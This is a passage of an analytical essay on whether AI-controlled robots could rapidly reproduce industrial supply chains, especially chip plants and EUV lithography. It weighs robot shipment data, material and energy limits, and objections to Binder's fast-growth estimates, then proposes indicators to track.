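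The two counts differ on how the robots are used. According to TechNode, more than 70% went to industrial and commercial uses. Counterpoint Research puts over 60% in entertainment, research and the production of training data, with only 13% in manufacturing and 5% in warehouses and logistics. By Counterpoint's shares, about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots went to jobs that could contribute directly to making or moving goods. Much of the difference may come from the categories alone, since one survey might count a robot that attracts customers to a shop as commercial and the other might count it as entertainment.

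TechNode reports a forecast of 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 a year by 2030, which implies growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Binder cites an Epoch AI analysis that found 5 to 15 million a year plausible by 2030 if demand suddenly became enormous. That is 10 to 30 times the forecast, mostly because the two assume different demand.

Ordinary industrial robots are far more numerous, with about 5 million working in factories. Companies installed more than 600,000 in 2025, but the total rose by only about 410,000, so roughly 190,000 replaced robots that had left service. American companies installed 38,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), while China installed 295,000 in 2024.

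Some of these robots already help to make industrial equipment. Photographs published by the federation show Yaskawa robots assembling other robots and a mobile factory from the Italian company Comau installing mounts for solar panels in the field. But people organise the work, and these machines do only part of it. Even South Korea, the most automated country, has 1,066 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or more than nine employees per robot. The world average is 152, or about 66 employees per robot.

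New AI methods let robots handle objects without a fixed program. Binder mentions systems that can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. These systems are still far from being able to repair a lithography machine. His argument relies on AI becoming able to do every remote job, after which he expects it to control machines just as well. Remote-controlled machines have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s and now perform surgery, so a machine with simple hands can do delicate work if its operator is good enough. But people maintain those machines, and a robot workforce would also have to maintain itself.

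### Objections and replies

Economists often point out that output depends on the tasks that are hardest to improve. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks weak links, and say in the subtitle of *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that they "Tame the Growth Explosion". If machines can do 95% of the work in an economy, a shortage of people for the other 5% might still limit total output.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a summary of his work, Binder (2026) answers that people whose jobs are automated could do the jobs that remain. If people are still needed for one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold (a little more than four doublings) before it runs out of workers, and he expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then. This is convincing for tasks that most people could learn, such as carrying parts or clearing a jammed machine. It doesn't help much if the missing task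 is aligning the optics of an EUV machine, because a laid-off accountant couldn't learn to do that quickly.

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not. This finding supports Binder's focus on whether machines can make more machines, but leaves open how complete the automation has to be.

Raw materials would slow growth, but probably not prevent it. Davidson and Hadshar note that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or got better at mining. Binder estimates that doubling the economy's stock of buildings and equipment would take about as much copper as people have mined in all of history, and that mining a ton of copper would then require about 1.4 times as much equipment because the ore would get poorer. Iron and aluminium are plentiful, and aluminium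 can replace copper in most wiring.

Oil is a tighter limit. Doubling the stock would use 700 billion to 1 trillion of the 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels left, and a fivefold increase would be impossible with today's methods. Nuclear power would allow a doubling about every 1.4 years on wartime schedules, and solar power with four hours of battery storage about every 1.5 years, not counting construction delays. Binder agreed with a reader's objection that four hours of storage isn't enough for a reliable supply. Adding batteries would slow the solar option.

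People might also prefer to consume what the robots make. Binder calculates that if they reinvested half the output, the economy would double every 20 months instead of every year or so. He expects competition to keep investment high, because a country that reinvested everything would soon outproduce one that didn't.

He responds similarly to the possibility of regulation, arguing that if one state or country banned the robots, another would allow them and become much richer. This is persuasive for ordinary factories, which investors can build almost anywhere, but weak for chips, because a handful of companies in a few countries control the necessary machines and their governments could refuse to export them. A country that welcomed robots but couldn't buy an EUV machine would have to develop its own or make do with older chips.

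Binder also considers slow adoption a minor problem, since a delay of a few years matters little when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But such a delay greatly affects estimates of how many copies will run in a particular year. If the economy doubles every year, a three-year delay leaves it an eighth of the size it would otherwise have been.

A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right. The American tables are solid evidence that present-day industry makes enough equipment to reproduce itself quickly if labour is no obstacle. But while they record what chip plants buy, they can't show whether robots could learn to build and run a chip plant.

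### Studying one technology at a time

In July 2026, Epoch AI proposed that researchers investigate questions like this by precisely defining one future technology, stating what AI they are assuming, and estimating how long that AI would need to develop the technology or what resources it would take. The assumptions might include the number of AI workers, their speed and the machines they could control.

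Epoch AI could think of only one public example, Binder's work on energy. He designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that the system could double in weeks. If so, electricity might stop limiting how fast an automated economy can grow, but it is still unclear whether the same is true of chips.

Epoch AI argues that such studies can have predictive value, though some people doubt it. It cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid fuel could get a rocket to space, 41 years before one reached it. It admits that it chose successful examples and that the failures might look much worse. It also argues that researchers can learn something without understanding superintelligence. If a billion AIs as good as human experts could build a technology in a few years, more capable AIs could too. If the expert-level AIs couldn't, the study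 would still show which ability they lacked.

A chip plant would be a better first subject to study than the interstellar probes and molecular machines that Epoch AI mentions, because working chip plants already exist. Researchers could list every machine and material needed to make one H100-class chip, find those with only one supplier, and estimate how long AI-directed robots would take to reproduce each. Repeating this for older chips would show how much computing power a self-reproducing industry would have to give up to use a simpler plant.

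### Signs that machines can reproduce the supply chain

Robot shipments are easy to count but don't show how much the robots do without help. Manufacturers could also publish how many human hours it takes to make each robot, including hours at suppliers, and to keep it working for a year. If both figures halved each time production doubled, the same human workforce could support a growing number of robots. If they stayed the same, ten times as many robots would need ten times as many people.

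For chips, the most revealing test would be a new plant in a country without experienced staff. Its owner could report how long AI took to raise the yield to that of an established plant, and how many experts had to visit. Reaching that yield in months with no visiting experts would be strong evidence for Cotra's view that AI can acquire unwritten knowledge. If dozens of engineers still had to come from Taiwan, Lee's doubts would look justified.

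ASML's yearly output of EUV machines would be the simplest figure to follow. If it began to double every year, or a second company used AI to produce a working rival machine, the main reason to doubt Binder's estimate would be much weaker. If robot production doubled every year while production of lithography machines kept growing at 15.6%, after five years the world would make 32 times as many robots but only about twice as many of the machines that print their chips.
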